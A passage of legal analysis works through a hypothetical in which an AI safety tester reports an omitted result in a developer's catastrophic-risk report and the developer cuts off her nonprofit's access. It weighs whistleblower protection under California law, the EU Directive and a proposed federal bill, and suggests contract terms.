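The developer's strongest argument under California law is that the tester reported too early. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but on day 3 the developer had not published one. It is uncertain whether section 1102.5 protects a report about a statement that an employer's partner is about to make. The tester could largely avoid this problem by sending both offices a short update on day 10 with the published report attached, because she would then be reporting something the developer had already done. The developer could still argue that leaving out one result did not make the whole report misleading.

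The EU row has a similar weakness, because the developer had not yet released the model on day 3. However, the planned EU release makes it easier to argue that a breach was very likely. With an ordinary Californian contract, she would probably have no protection under the Directive.

The developer ended the nonprofit's access 38 days after the report, so the 90-day presumption of retaliation in AIWI's version of the Act would apply. The developer would have to prove that its testing priorities really had changed. An email from day 21 complaining about the Attorney General's questions would help the nonprofit. Even if the nonprofit won, it would get no back pay, and the court might not restore its access.

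Extending the ban on retaliation to the developer would change the outcome most. AIWI would do this by widening the definition of "employer", and none of its other changes would help in this case if Congress adopted it alone. Replacing "individual" with "person" would let the nonprofit bring a claim, but the developer pays the nonprofit nothing and so would still not be an employer under the bill. The 90-day presumption would not help because it applies only to employers. With the wider definition alone, the tester could try to sue the developer for ending her work on the model, but the nonprofit could not. Replacing "individual" with "person" would be the next most valuable change, because most of the loss is the nonprofit's.

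The nonprofit could have protected itself better without any new law. If its access agreement had allowed early termination only for a security breach or misuse of the model, ending access because of "new testing priorities" would have been a breach of contract, and the nonprofit would not have had to prove that the report was the reason. A court might still award little money for the loss of free access, so the agreement should also set the compensation, perhaps at the staff costs of the interrupted test.
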